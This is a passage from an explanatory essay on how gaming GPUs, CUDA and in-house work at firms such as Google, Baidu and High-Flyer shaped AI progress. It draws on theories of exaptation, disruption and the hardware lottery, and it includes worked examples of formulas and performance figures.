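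The greater speed allowed much larger networks. Raina and colleagues found that deep belief networks in four earlier projects had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They aimed for 100 million and could train a four-layer network with 96 million. They estimated that the GPU cut the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to about a day. Each unit in this network took input from only a small patch of the image, so training required many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. This limited the speed-up in tests of such layers to about tenfold.

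Moving data to and from the card remained a problem, as it had been for Oh and Jung. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on calculation. That share can't be right, because the multiplication involves about two billion operations, and doing them in a tenth of a millisecond would require 20,000 GFLOPS, nearly 20 times what a later group measured on a card from 2012. But they had a sound remedy, which was to keep the weights in the card's memory throughout training and send over the examples in large batches.

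In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, then at the University of Toronto, described his first convolutional network for a GPU in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. The convolutions ran 125 to 150 times as fast on the GPU as on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo processor. The network trained in about 20 minutes and sorted small color photographs into ten classes with 58% accuracy, below the 65% he had reached with other methods. He proposed networks with several convolutional layers as the next step. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, also reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude with CUDA.

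Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the additional speed to test the widespread belief that plain networks with many layers learned poorly. Other researchers had developed more complicated methods to replace these networks, but Cireşan and colleagues suspected that they just needed more training. They trained five plain networks, with 1.3 to 12.1 million weights, on a GTX 280 graphics card that did the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. To keep the networks from memorizing the 60,000 training images, they slightly distorted every image before each pass through the data.

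The best network built by Cireşan and colleagues misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the previous record was 39. A difference of four digits is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it at least matched far more elaborate systems. Training it took 114.5 hours. At one fortieth of the speed, it would have taken more than six months, which explains why nobody had tried it. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their training algorithm was decades old, although the distorted images also contributed to the result.

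### AlexNet and the YouTube experiment

Three years after his first report, Krizhevsky, working with Sutskever and Hinton, trained the network now known as AlexNet on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). AlexNet had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, and they split it between two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. On test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses 18.9% of the time, considerably less often than with earlier methods.

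Training took five to six days. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the size of the network was limited mainly by the memory of the cards and by how long they were willing to train. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Nvidia was going to make faster GPUs for gamers anyway, so part of their research plan depended on gamers paying for better hardware.

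Google's experiment with YouTube images the same year instead used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days, according to Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They replicated the main result at Stanford with three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards and two quad-core CPUs, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker's figures of four GPUs and two CPU cores are therefore too low, and probably describe a single machine.

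The Stanford network had about 1.8 billion parameters and, like Google's, learned from unlabeled YouTube images. One of its units could tell images with faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. Andrew Ng worked on both experiments and had co-written the 2009 paper that trained networks on a gaming card. Google still chose CPUs, so even people who knew about the GPU results did not always rely on them.

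The Stanford system needed a fast network as well as gaming cards. Copying a gigabyte of weights between machines over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds, while a card could process an image in milliseconds. Coates and colleagues therefore bought InfiniBand, a much faster network connection common in supercomputers. They also changed the neural network to suit the chips. Their first program reached 300 GFLOPS on cards capable of more than 1,000. After they arranged the units in blocks, so that every unit in a block took input from the same patch of the image, a GTX 680 reached between 702 and 885 GFLOPS.

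They used all 16 of their machines to train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. Cheap computing had made a network of that size possible, but they didn't know how to use it well, and it was worse at recognizing faces, bodies and cats than the smaller one.

| Experiment | Graphics hardware | Largest network | Gain over CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | A few thousand weights | 20 times as fast (running only) |
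| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 0.8 million | Up to 3.3 times; 1.5 against tuned code |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Card with pixel shaders | 0.13 million (example) | 3.1 to 4.1 times |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | 96 million | 12 to 72 times for single layers |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | 12.1 million | 40 times |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | 60 million | No direct comparison |
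| Coates and colleagues, 2013 | 12 GTX 680s (64 for the largest) | 11.2 billion | 3 machines instead of 1,000 |

The jump in speed between 2006 and 2009 coincides with CUDA, but not all of it was due to CUDA, since the cards themselves had also become much faster. It is clearer that CUDA let more people do the work. Krizhevsky, or any student with a gaming card, could write a fast convolution without having to express it as graphics operations.

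### How deliberate Nvidia's bet was

Nvidia had to pay for CUDA even though few gamers had any use for it. That doesn't fit well with the common view that the match between games and neural networks was a lucky accident, in which Nvidia made chips for games and researchers happened to find another use for them.

Nvidia put CUDA into its ordinary gaming cards, so gamers helped pay for a feature that most of them never used. How much they paid is hard to establish, because the $475 million Nvidia spent on the G80 covered both graphics and computing, and CUDA needed software and support for years afterwards. If a tenth of the G80's budget went to features that only CUDA used, that would be $4.75 per card on sales of 10 million.

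Neural networks are unlikely to have been the original reason for the G80. The chip took four years to develop, so work on it began around 2002, before Brook and before Oh and Jung's experiment. But Nvidia did take an early interest in using graphics chips for general computing. Its 2004 programming book *GPU Gems* included a chapter called *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, in which two Stanford researchers, Buck and Purcell, counted more than a dozen papers on such uses at graphics conferences. By 2005 Ian Buck, who was also the lead author of the Brook paper, was working at Nvidia, and he later led the development of CUDA.

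The likely customers were scientists and engineers. Before his thesis, *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, Buck had worked on Merrimac, a supercomputer design. In a survey written just before CUDA, Owens and colleagues introduced GPGPU with examples such as numerical computing, physical simulation and data mining, and regretted that the lack of 64-bit arithmetic kept GPUs out of much large-scale science. Nvidia added 64-bit arithmetic in 2008. Neural networks didn't need it. They were suited to 16-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia added to its datacenter chips only in 2016.

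But Buck, at least, knew about neural networks, having co-written the 2005 paper that trained them on gaming cards. The paper gives his affiliation as Stanford and notes that he had since moved to Nvidia, so it doesn't show that Nvidia had commissioned the work. Microsoft, where his two co-authors worked, took the idea seriously enough to apply for a patent, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2007).

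Nvidia's software suggests that neural networks were not yet a priority for the company. When Krizhevsky looked for a fast convolution in 2009, Nvidia's CUDA kit had one only for separable filters, which split into a horizontal and a vertical step. These are enough for simple image effects such as blurring, but the filters a neural network learns generally don't split this way, so he wrote his own. Nvidia did supply a library for multiplying matrices, but scientists needed that too. By 2013 Nvidia was directly involved in the research, and its employee Bryan Catanzaro co-wrote the Stanford paper on the YouTube experiment.

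On this evidence, Nvidia seems to have bet deliberately on general computing without knowing which use would pay off. Chance played a larger part earlier, when game developers asked for fast parallel arithmetic that happened to suit neural networks. Steinkraus and colleagues also made a deliberate choice, picking neural networks because they suited the chip. Before writing any shaders, they considered several other popular machine-learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, and rejected them because these methods needed too much memory access.

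## How a technology built for one use takes over another

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on photographs using the same graphics cards Nvidia sold to gamers, and the effect on AI was dramatic. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, calls this kind of move speciation, a term from biology. A new species can form when part of a population ends up in a different environment and adapts to it. Levinthal argues that something similar happens when someone applies an existing technology to a new use, often with little modification. Buyers in the new market judge it by different standards and have more or less money to spend, so it develops in a different direction. The new form may then spread to other uses and replace older technologies.

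Adner and Levinthal (2002) conclude in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* that in a technological revolution, the use of a technology typically changes suddenly, while the technology itself improves gradually. Their examples include the internet and wireless communication, which Levinthal had already traced from its beginnings to the mobile phone.

Heinrich Hertz built his equipment in the 1880s to test a theory of electromagnetic waves, and the waves only had to cross a room. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used similar spark transmitters to send Morse code. Ships at sea could not use a telegraph cable, so navies and shipping companies were willing to pay for longer range. Transmitting speech required a continuous wave, but a spark produces only short bursts. Vacuum tubes eventually solved that problem, and broadcasting followed.

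| Step | Wireless | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original use | Testing a theory in physics | Drawing game scenes |
| Move with little change | Morse code sent with spark transmitters | Neural networks trained on gaming cards |
| New demands | Range, then speech | More memory, fast 16-bit arithmetic |
| New resources | Money from navies and shipping companies | Research and datacenter budgets |
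| Spread to other uses | Broadcasting, then mobile phones in place of wired ones | Chips designed for AI reach scientific computing |

Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, writes that chip companies now put AI first in their plans, even at the expense of traditional scientific computing. That fits Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that 64-bit performance has grown slowly. Scientists adopted graphics chips before most AI researchers did, and they now buy chips designed mainly for AI, much as AI researchers once bought chips designed for graphics.

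### Luck and foresight

Speciation describes how a technology develops after it moves. A related term, exaptation, means using a feature for something other than its original purpose. *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) takes the term from evolutionary biology, where it contrasts with adaptation, the shaping of a feature for its current job. One of the paper's examples is the compact disc, which James Russell developed at a laboratory in Richland, Washington, to play music without the wear that a needle causes. Researchers there had large amounts of experimental data to store and began putting it on the discs.

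A feature can be available for a new use even if the original buyers never wanted it, as with CUDA in gaming cards. Dew and colleagues also mention features that are a nuisance in the original product. Plastics makers after the Second World War, for example, built much of their business on unwanted by-products of oil refining.

Dew and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of a technology in advance, because they depend on circumstances that have not yet arisen. Their main case, Thomas Edison's phonograph, supports a weaker claim, that an inventor can foresee what a machine could do but misjudge what people will pay for. In 1878 Edison published a list of ten uses, with dictation first and music fourth. He sold the machine to offices for ten years, and at one point declared that it had no commercial value. Other entrepreneurs turned it into the coin-operated jukebox, its first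 major use. Edison's list had included music but not the jukebox.

Corning, an American glass company, is a case where luck and foresight are easier to separate. In the 1930s one of its chemists, Franklin Hyde, found a way to make extremely pure glass by burning a silicon compound in a flame. Thirty years later, two engineers in Britain, Charles Kao and George Hockham, calculated that glass fibers could carry telephone calls if they lost no more than 20 decibels of light per kilometer. The share of light left after a kilometer is

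$$10^{-L/10}$$

where *L* is the loss in decibels, so 20 decibels leaves 1%. Ordinary glass was nowhere near that. Corning's researchers started from Hyde's glass, and in 1970 they made a fiber with a loss of about 17 decibels, which leaves 2%.

Corning was lucky to have the process, because Hyde could not have been planning for optical fiber, but the company deliberately chose to use it for a known target. Gino Cattani, who studied Corning's history, uses the term "preadaptation" in *Preadaptation, Firm Heterogeneity, and Technological Performance* (2005) for experience that a firm builds up without anticipating its later use. He separates luck from choice in his hypotheses about fiber-optics firms between 1970 and 1995. A firm should do better if it has more relevant skills from earlier work, and also if it builds on them. Dew (2007), in *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation*,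 finds Cattani's term confusing and prefers "exaptation".

Nvidia's history also combines luck with a deliberate choice, but the company had a less specific goal when it released CUDA than Corning did in the late 1960s. Corning knew that it was making fiber for telephone calls and how clear the glass had to be.

### How often inventions find unintended uses

People write histories of the phonograph and the compact disc because those technologies succeeded, so the histories cannot show how often a technology built for one use takes over another. The same problem affects a figure that Dew and colleagues quote from the physiologist Julius Comroe. They write that 41% of basic scientific discoveries had no immediate use but found one within about 25 years. Comroe had worked backward. He and a colleague picked major advances in heart and lung medicine, identified the research that had made them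 possible, and found that 41% of it had not been aimed at a medical problem. The figure helps explain where medical advances come from, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries without an obvious use ever find one.

In *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) followed 83 drugs until 2013. These were all the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1998 to 2000, except two withdrawn for safety reasons. Medicine suits this kind of study because regulators record what a drug is for when it enters the market, and doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions. A commercial database tracks those later uses. Two of the researchers judged whether each one was really a different use, based on the disease and how the drug acts on the body. They excluded 26 uses already published before the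 drug went on sale.

Of the drugs' 430 later uses, 179, or about 42%, were exaptations. The share depends on what counts as an exaptation. An automatic method based on the distance between two diseases in a standard medical classification gave 224, or 52%.

Exaptations, or new uses, were also unevenly distributed. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had none, while thalidomide had 45, the most of any drug. Thalidomide began as a sedative in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects, and later turned out to treat a painful complication of leprosy. Without it, the average falls from 2.2 exaptations per drug to 1.6.

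Andriani and colleagues call a use of a drug radical if it provides the first good treatment for a condition. Roughly 20 of the 430 later uses were radical, and about 19 of those (95%) were exaptations, seven of them from thalidomide alone. Only about 10% of the exaptations were radical. A breakthrough treatment therefore usually turns out to be a drug developed for something else, but a new use of a drug is likely to bring only a modest improvement.

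The percentages may not apply to computer chips, because drugs move to new uses unchanged, whereas Nvidia had to redesign its chips to get the most out of them for AI. However, earlier research on some of the same drugs found that users, mainly doctors, discovered most of the later uses. Users of graphics cards, at universities and at Microsoft, were likewise the first to train neural networks on them.

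*Measuring Exaptation* also makes a distinction that helps show which new uses can be foreseen. Marsilid, a tuberculosis drug, became the first antidepressant after doctors noticed that it made patients euphoric. Nobody could have predicted this use, because the idea that chemical imbalances play a part in depression came from the discovery. But a physicist could have predicted the use of radar equipment in radio astronomy, because it detected the same kind of waves the equipment had been built for.

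The graphics chip is much closer to radar than to Marsilid. Drawing images and training neural networks rely on the same arithmetic, and by 2002, when pixel shaders could handle floating-point numbers, anyone who knew both fields had the facts needed to connect them. Hooker calls neural network training "an entirely unimagined use case" for the chip, which may be true of the engineers who designed the first ones.

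Few people knew both fields, however, and their starting point may matter. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who turn IKEA furniture into other things, argues that people find new uses more easily when they start with a problem than when they start with a product. Both approaches led to neural networks on GPUs. Steinkraus and colleagues started with a chip and looked for a learning method that suited it, while Cireşan and colleagues started with a problem, a training run that would have taken six months on a CPU.

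### Entry through neglected markets

A technology that has found a new use still has to compete with what people already use for that purpose. The best-known account of this is the theory of disruption in Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which is based largely on disk drives. Makers of large drives listened to their main customers, who wanted more storage. Smaller drives held too little for those customers, but makers of desktop computers bought them because they were compact and cheaper. Those sales paid for improvements, and eventually small drives held enough for larger computers too.

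The timing depends on two growth rates. If established customers need *D* megabytes and the small drive holds *S*, and these grow at yearly rates *d* and *s*, the small drive catches up after

$$t=\frac{\ln(D/S)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+s}{1+d}\right)}$$

years. Suppose customers need 40 megabytes, rising by 25% a year, and the small drive holds 10, rising by 50% a year. It is good enough after about seven and a half years. The makers of large drives can see the small ones on sale throughout that time, but their own customers keep telling them not to bother.

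Graphics chips fit this pattern only in part. They started out inferior for scientific work that needs 64-bit numbers, as small disk drives did for large computers. For neural networks, the difficulty of programming the chips held back their use, rather than a lack of speed. They also haven't displaced the CPU, which still runs the operating system and prepares the data in AI servers.

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein give more weight to software in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999). They study platforms, meaning standard components together with the programs and skills people have built around them. Buyers who switch to a rival platform have to abandon all of that at once, so a better machine alone seldom wins. New platforms have instead started with customers whom the established one served badly. Minicomputers began with scientists and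 engineers while IBM dominated business computing, and microcomputers began with hobbyists. Both gained their own software before they competed with the older machines.

This explains CUDA's importance better than disruption does. Nvidia could put a second platform into millions of gamers' computers because a graphics card didn't need to replace the first. A student who wrote a neural network in CUDA could then count on other researchers having cards that would run it. The Connection Machine and the neural-network chips of the 1990s had no such base of users.

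### The hardware lottery

Markets outside AI supply technology to the field and also influence which of its ideas succeed, because researchers tend to pursue methods that run well on the machines they can afford. Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept them, and she attributes much of the delay to CPUs. In the meantime, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. These systems ran well on ordinary processors, and the programming languages LISP and Prolog suited them. Hooker argues that this convenience contributed to their long popularity, so hardware may have held neural networks back before it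 later helped them succeed.

Researchers sometimes openly chose methods to suit the hardware. Steinkraus and colleagues picked neural networks to suit a graphics card, and Coates and colleagues rearranged their networks to run faster. Neither group claimed that its choice was a better model of learning.

Capsule networks are Hooker's example of a possible loser. In an ordinary network each unit produces a single number. A capsule is a group of units that produces a list of numbers, or vector, whose length represents how likely it is that some object is present and whose direction represents properties such as its position and tilt. To turn lengths into something like probabilities, the network shrinks each vector **s** to

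$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

The vector (3, 4), which has length 5, keeps its direction but shrinks to length 25/26, or about 0.96. A vector of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.2.

In a capsule network, capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict the position and tilt of the face they belong to. The network gives more weight to predictions that agree, recalculates the face, and repeats this for several rounds. The aim was to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles, which convolutional networks do poorly. But each round depends on the one before, and the work consists of many small operations instead of a few large matrix multiplications. Hooker cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chip, the tensor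 processing unit (TPU).

That explains why capsule networks were hard to test at scale. It doesn't show that they would have succeeded on other hardware, because an idea that runs slowly may also be a bad one. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to establish.

More recent arguments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, and almost all the computation is matrix multiplication. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that the economics of GPUs made transformers "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". He points out that AI developers now use nearly the same design for text, images and sound, while different areas of the human brain have different structures. He also notes that convolutional networks learned to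 recognize images from much less data than later designs needed.

The transformer's history partly supports the "hardware lottery" argument, which holds that a method can win because it suits the available hardware rather than because it is better. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, presented it as easier to run in parallel than the recurrent networks of the time, which read a sentence one word at a time. But the researchers chose the design with the hardware in mind, so "lottery" is not quite the right word. The transformer also translated better than its rivals. The brain is evidence that another way of arranging computation can work in living tissue, which has very different constraints.

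Much of the disagreement is about what "better" means. If it means learning more per dollar at current prices, then suiting the hardware is part of being better, and transformers deserve their success. Hooker and Seol mean what an idea could achieve if chips suited it equally well, which nobody can measure without building the chips. Yazdanbakhsh argues that the lottery speeds up research by concentrating it on methods that already run well, but can also delay ideas that don't fit the hardware. For graphics chips, the faster research is well documented. There is much less evidence of the delay, as one would expect if the losing ideas were never tested at scale.

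### Whether the theory predicts anything

Some major technologies never moved from one use to another. The jet engine replaced the propeller engine in aircraft, and radial tires replaced older designs on the same cars. AI researchers used CPUs for decades while the chips improved in their original market. The TPU is an exception within AI because Google designed it for neural networks from the start, though by then work on graphics chips had shown that neural networks were worth a special chip. Yazdanbakhsh credits the TPU with 30 to 80 times the usual performance per watt.

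Adner and Levinthal claim only that change *typically* comes through a new use, so a few exceptions don't refute them. But histories of wireless and the internet can't show how often this happens. A fair test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, as the drug study did. It would also need to define "new use". A disk drive that moves from a minicomputer to a desktop still stores data, so a stricter definition would exclude it.

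Graphics chips have borne out one of the theory's predictions. Levinthal wrote in 1998, before programmable pixel shaders existed, that a technology in a new market will start to develop differently because buyers there want different things. Nvidia's addition of 16-bit arithmetic to its datacenter chips is a clear example.

Predicting which technology will succeed in a new use is harder. By the summer of 2008, two chips from the games market were being used in scientific computing. Cell had just powered Roadrunner, the first petaflop computer, while Nvidia's graphics chip had no comparable record. Both fit the idea of speciation, since they had moved with fairly little change and had game sales behind them. Cell looked more likely to succeed, but within five years Roadrunner had shut down and Sony had chosen a different kind of processor for the PlayStation 4.

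The reasons are easy to give in hindsight. Graphics cards got a new design every year and CUDA made them easier to program, while Cell depended on one console that Sony didn't replace for seven years. Someone could have checked these things in 2008. They suggest that a forecaster would learn more by asking whether a technology's original buyers will keep paying for improvements, and whether outsiders can get hold of it and program it cheaply, than by asking whether it comes from another market. But other chips might have passed the same checks and still failed to find a second use, and business historians seldom write about those.

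## How search, advertising and trading firms built AI capacity out of public view

Search companies and hedge funds, unlike makers of graphics cards, develop AI for their own use, with data and machines they already have. They have kept some of this work secret for years and published other work almost immediately, so secrecy explains only some of the surprises.

### Google's translation models

In the 2000s Google needed a way to translate web pages automatically. Its method was to search for the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

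$$P(e)\times P(f\mid e)$$

where *f* is the French sentence to translate. The second factor is the probability that *e* would be translated as *f*, which a program can estimate from texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. The first is the probability that anyone would write *e* at all, and a program that estimates it is called a language model. It needs only English text, which a search company has in enormous quantities.

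In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), almost seven times the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Unlike GPT-3, which is a neural network, Google's models were tables of how often short sequences of words, known as n-grams, occurred in the text. The largest had 300 billion entries.

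To estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "a red", the program divides the number of times "a red wheelbarrow" occurs by the number of times "a red" occurs. Plenty of sensible sequences never occur even in a huge collection of text, and because the program multiplies the probabilities of all the words, one zero would rule out the whole sentence. The remedy, which Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain in a patent application with the same title, is to drop the earliest word, try again and apply a penalty λ:

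$$S(w_3\mid w_1w_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{count}(w_1w_2w_3)}{\text{count}(w_1w_2)}&\text{if the sequence occurs}\\[2mm]\lambda\,S(w_3\mid w_2)&\text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose "a red wheelbarrow" never occurs, "red wheelbarrow" occurs 30 times and "red" occurs 100,000 times. With a penalty of 0.4, the score is 0.4 × 30/100,000 = 0.00012.

Brants and colleagues called this method Stupid Backoff. It takes less computation than the usual method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, but unlike Kneser-Ney it doesn't produce true probabilities, because its scores don't add up to 1. Its quality approached that of Kneser-Ney as the amount of text grew, probably because the program had to fall back on shorter sequences less often.

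Google soon made this work public, presenting it at a conference in June 2007. It had already released word counts from a trillion tokens of web text, omitting sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times. However, few universities could have repeated the full experiment.

Outsiders also lacked access to some of Google's data. *Voice Search Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2011) describes a model trained on 230 billion words of Google search queries. A small version with 15 million n-grams had a perplexity of 190, meaning that predicting each word was about as uncertain as choosing among 190 equally likely words. A version with 12.7 billion n-grams reduced that to 108. Publishing these figures did little to help competitors, who would have needed a similar collection of queries to make use of them.

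### A chip for voice search

Voice search also led Google to design its own chip, the TPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it at first, because the few programs that would benefit could use spare capacity in its datacenters almost for free. That may also be why Google ran its YouTube experiment on 16,000 CPU cores.

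In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that the company would have to double its datacenters if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognized the speech. Three minutes is 1/480 of a day, so if a billion people did this, an average of about two million would be speaking at any moment. Google started an urgent project to build a chip for running trained networks, with a target of ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team designed and built the chip, called the TPU, and had it working in datacenters within 15 months.

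Running a trained network takes less precision than training one, as Steinkraus and colleagues had found with ATI's 24-bit card. Google went much further and used 8-bit integers in its TPU. Multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total in every clock cycle. With 65,536 units each doing two operations per cycle, at 700 million cycles a second, the chip can perform about 92 trillion operations a second.

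Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same datacenters. On average, the TPU ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. The K80 was only slightly faster than the CPU, partly because GPUs are most efficient with large batches of requests, and users expect answers too quickly to wait for a large batch to fill. The comparison was fair for 2015, but The Register's *Revealed* (2017) pointed out that newer chips had since overtaken both the CPU and the GPU.

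Google began using TPUs in 2015 and told the public about a year later, on May 18, 2016. The announcement, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016), called the work "a stealthy project" and put the gain in performance per watt at about tenfold, equivalent to seven years of normal progress. AnandTech's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit* noted that Google was still keeping the design to itself. Google published the design the following spring, about two years after it began using the chip.

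The delay made AI progress harder to judge from the outside. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It ran on TPUs, which Google had not yet disclosed, so outsiders estimating how much computing power it needed would not have known to account for them.

Chip designers elsewhere also misjudged what a company like Google needed. Most were building chips for convolutional networks like AlexNet. Jouppi and colleagues report that these made up only 5% of the TPU's workload in July 2016. Fully connected networks made up 61%, and recurrent networks 29%.

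### The transformer in translation and search

Google published the transformer without any comparable delay. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, developed it for translation, where the best systems mostly relied on recurrent or convolutional networks. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to decide how much of each value to mix in:

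$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. Suppose it is 4, and comparing one word's query with three keys gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises *e* to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first value therefore gets about two-thirds of the weight in the word's new representation. During training, all the comparisons for a sentence can run at once.

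The larger of two transformers scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 after training for 12 hours on eight Nvidia GPUs, with about one twenty-third of the computation used to train the earlier system.

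Translation was a Google product, but Vaswani and colleagues worked in Google's research groups and used public test data. By the definition used here, their work was mainstream research from the start, although a search company paid for it.

Google released BERT, a transformer model, for anyone to download in 2018, about a year before its own search engine began using BERT models to interpret queries in 2019. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* estimates that the models would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. For the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the old system overlooked the "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Some of the models needed so much computing power that Google ran them on its latest TPUs.

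### Baidu's study of data and error

Baidu, the Chinese search company, wanted to know how much collecting more data would improve a product. A company could decide to buy more data and computing power, while inventing better networks was unpredictable. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes buying more data and computing power as the lower-risk approach.

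For each task, they trained networks on a small part of a dataset, roughly doubled the amount of data, looked for the best size of network and repeated the process. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Over a wide range, the error ε followed a power law in the number of training examples *m*:

$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha\,m^{\beta}$$

The exponent β is negative and determines how fast the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, and halving the error takes 2^(−1/β) times as much data.

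| Task | Measure of error | β | Reduction from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Average loss | −0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

The last figure shows why such small exponents matter, but it extends the curve well beyond the data. Hestness and colleagues used between 0.1% and 40% of their text collection, only a 400-fold range. They also found that the law fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images of each kind of object, their networks did little better than guessing.

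Different types of network gave almost the same exponent on the same task. A better design lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. A company could therefore compare designs on small datasets and estimate how much data and computing power it would need to reach a target.

The paper appeared in December 2017, two years before OpenAI's better-known work on scaling laws. OpenAI later used the same kind of curve, with computation in place of data and a constant added for errors that no model can avoid. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. A search company had thus published a useful tool for forecasting AI progress as measured by loss, which does not translate directly into what a model can do.

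### Very large advertising models

Search companies and social networks usually earn money when someone clicks on an ad, so they need to predict clicks. If one advertiser offers $2 a click and 1% of people would click, showing the ad earns 2 cents on average. If another offers 50 cents a click and 5% would click, showing that ad earns more, 2.5 cents, despite the lower offer. A slightly more accurate prediction is worth a lot when a company shows billions of ads.

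The networks that make such predictions became far larger than the best-known language models. Baidu engineers reported in 2020 that their advertising network took up about 10 terabytes. In 2021, Facebook engineers described a system that could train recommendation models with up to 12 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. These figures were public, but AI forecasters, who mostly compared language models and other research systems, paid them little attention.

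They had a fairly good reason. Most of the parameters in an advertising model belong to lookup tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, ad or web page. A table with 64 numbers for each of a billion users has 64 billion parameters, but predicting what one user will do uses only 64 of them. A language model of that size typically used all its parameters for every word. The size of an advertising model is therefore a poor guide to how much computation went into it or how generally capable it is. It better reflects the company's ability to store and update enormous models across many machines, which is also useful for other kinds of AI.

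### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, shows how a company outside the AI industry can acquire enough chips to compete in it. Liang Wenfeng founded it with college friends in 2015 to trade with computer models, and it adopted advanced AI techniques early, according to Fortune (2025). By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan.

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang, reports that High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015, about 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021. The last cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, cost around 1 billion yuan, or roughly $155 million. A yearly fee of 1% on the money High-Flyer managed would have covered this cost.

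It is less clear that trading required so many chips. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes them as a way to analyze financial data. Liang told Yu that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing, and that he had acted mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He was recruiting researchers at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize curiosity. Still, trading seems to have provided the money and the engineers more than a need for the chips.

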